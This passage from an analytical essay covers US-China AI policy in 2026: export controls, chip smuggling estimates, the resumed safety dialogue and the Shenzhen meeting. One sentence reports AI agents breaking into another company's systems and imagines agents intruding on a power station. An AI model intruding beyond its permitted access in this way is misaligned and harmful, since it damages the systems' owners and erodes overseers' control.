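In September 2026, when Amodei proposed that American companies slow down by no more than their lead over China, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, said AI rules should not be used to lock in existing advantages. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reported both remarks for the Global Times, a state newspaper. Scholars quoted there rarely contradict the government, so their comments are better evidence of Beijing's position than of independent opinion. The remarks do fit alesziegler's argument that China would refuse any deal that left it permanently behind.

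There is less evidence of what talk of a race has done inside China. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is a single second-hand story, but it matches critics' fear that American talk of a race would weaken Chinese advocates of caution. China's new safety framework suggests that those advocates still had some influence a year later.

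### What happened to the safety talks?

American and Chinese officials held a formal dialogue on AI in May 2024, then no other for more than two years (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Chip controls alone can't explain the break, because the first meeting took place 19 months after they began. The change of president explains it better. The two sides had also wanted different things from the dialogue. China treated it partly as a way to steady relations with America, as it had treated climate talks, while the American side ran it through the National Security Council and the State Department as a matter of security and technology (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*).

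Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. When Xi visited Washington in September, they agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' statements side by side. They are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and China's State Council wrote "AI".

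The channel could be useful. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power station's systems, as OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's that summer, Washington would need to assure Beijing that it was not a deliberate attack, and nobody knew how it would do so. But one investor pointed out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that neither government had said what counted as an incident or who would answer the call.

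The next meeting, in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, produced little. China said in its official account that the two countries should strengthen communication, prevent security risks and make sure that AI was always under human control. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not start major military operations without a person involved, which Thorbecke called "the lowest imaginable bar". This extended a 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

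Beijing went ahead with the meeting even though Washington had issued its rule on rented chips two days earlier. Trump suggested that his Commerce Secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" in relations, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). In this case at least, the wish for good relations seems to have weakened the controls more than the controls damaged relations.

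### Whose predictions have held?

Amodei underestimated smuggling. In January 2025 he thought smugglers could supply tens of thousands of chips, but Epoch AI estimates that they had supplied about 466,000 by the end of that year, many of them more powerful than the H100. He was right that they couldn't supply the millions he thought a leading AI would need. His forecast that China would take 10 to 15 years to catch up in chipmaking also looks reasonable so far, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three or four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

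Supporters of the controls also expected China to keep building its own chips even if America sold to it. The Institute for Progress (IFP) predicted that Beijing would create demand for Huawei's chips whatever America sold, and this is roughly what happened with the H20 and H200. That counts against Sacks's argument that American sales would give China less reason to make its own chips. But Egan's prediction that the H200 rule would "significantly boost China's AI capabilities" has not come true either, for the same reason. If Beijing itself limits imports of American chips, a ban on selling them to China makes less difference than either side supposed.

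Critics were right that the controls would make China retaliate and try harder to replace American chips, though Huawei's small output shows that China is still far from replacing them. Tadepalli's claim that the controls were "a declaration of hostility" fits the way Chinese officials describe them, but the hostility did not prevent talks. So far, Beijing's published plans do not bear out the fear that American talk of a race would drive China into one. That could change, since the plans now mention AGI, though cautiously.

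Neither side's main prediction about a treaty has been properly tested. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence that America is ahead gives him more freedom to talk to China, which supports the idea of bargaining from strength. But he also thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Washington has used its lead to hold talks, but it has not publicly offered to slow down or relax the controls in return for Chinese limits on AI.
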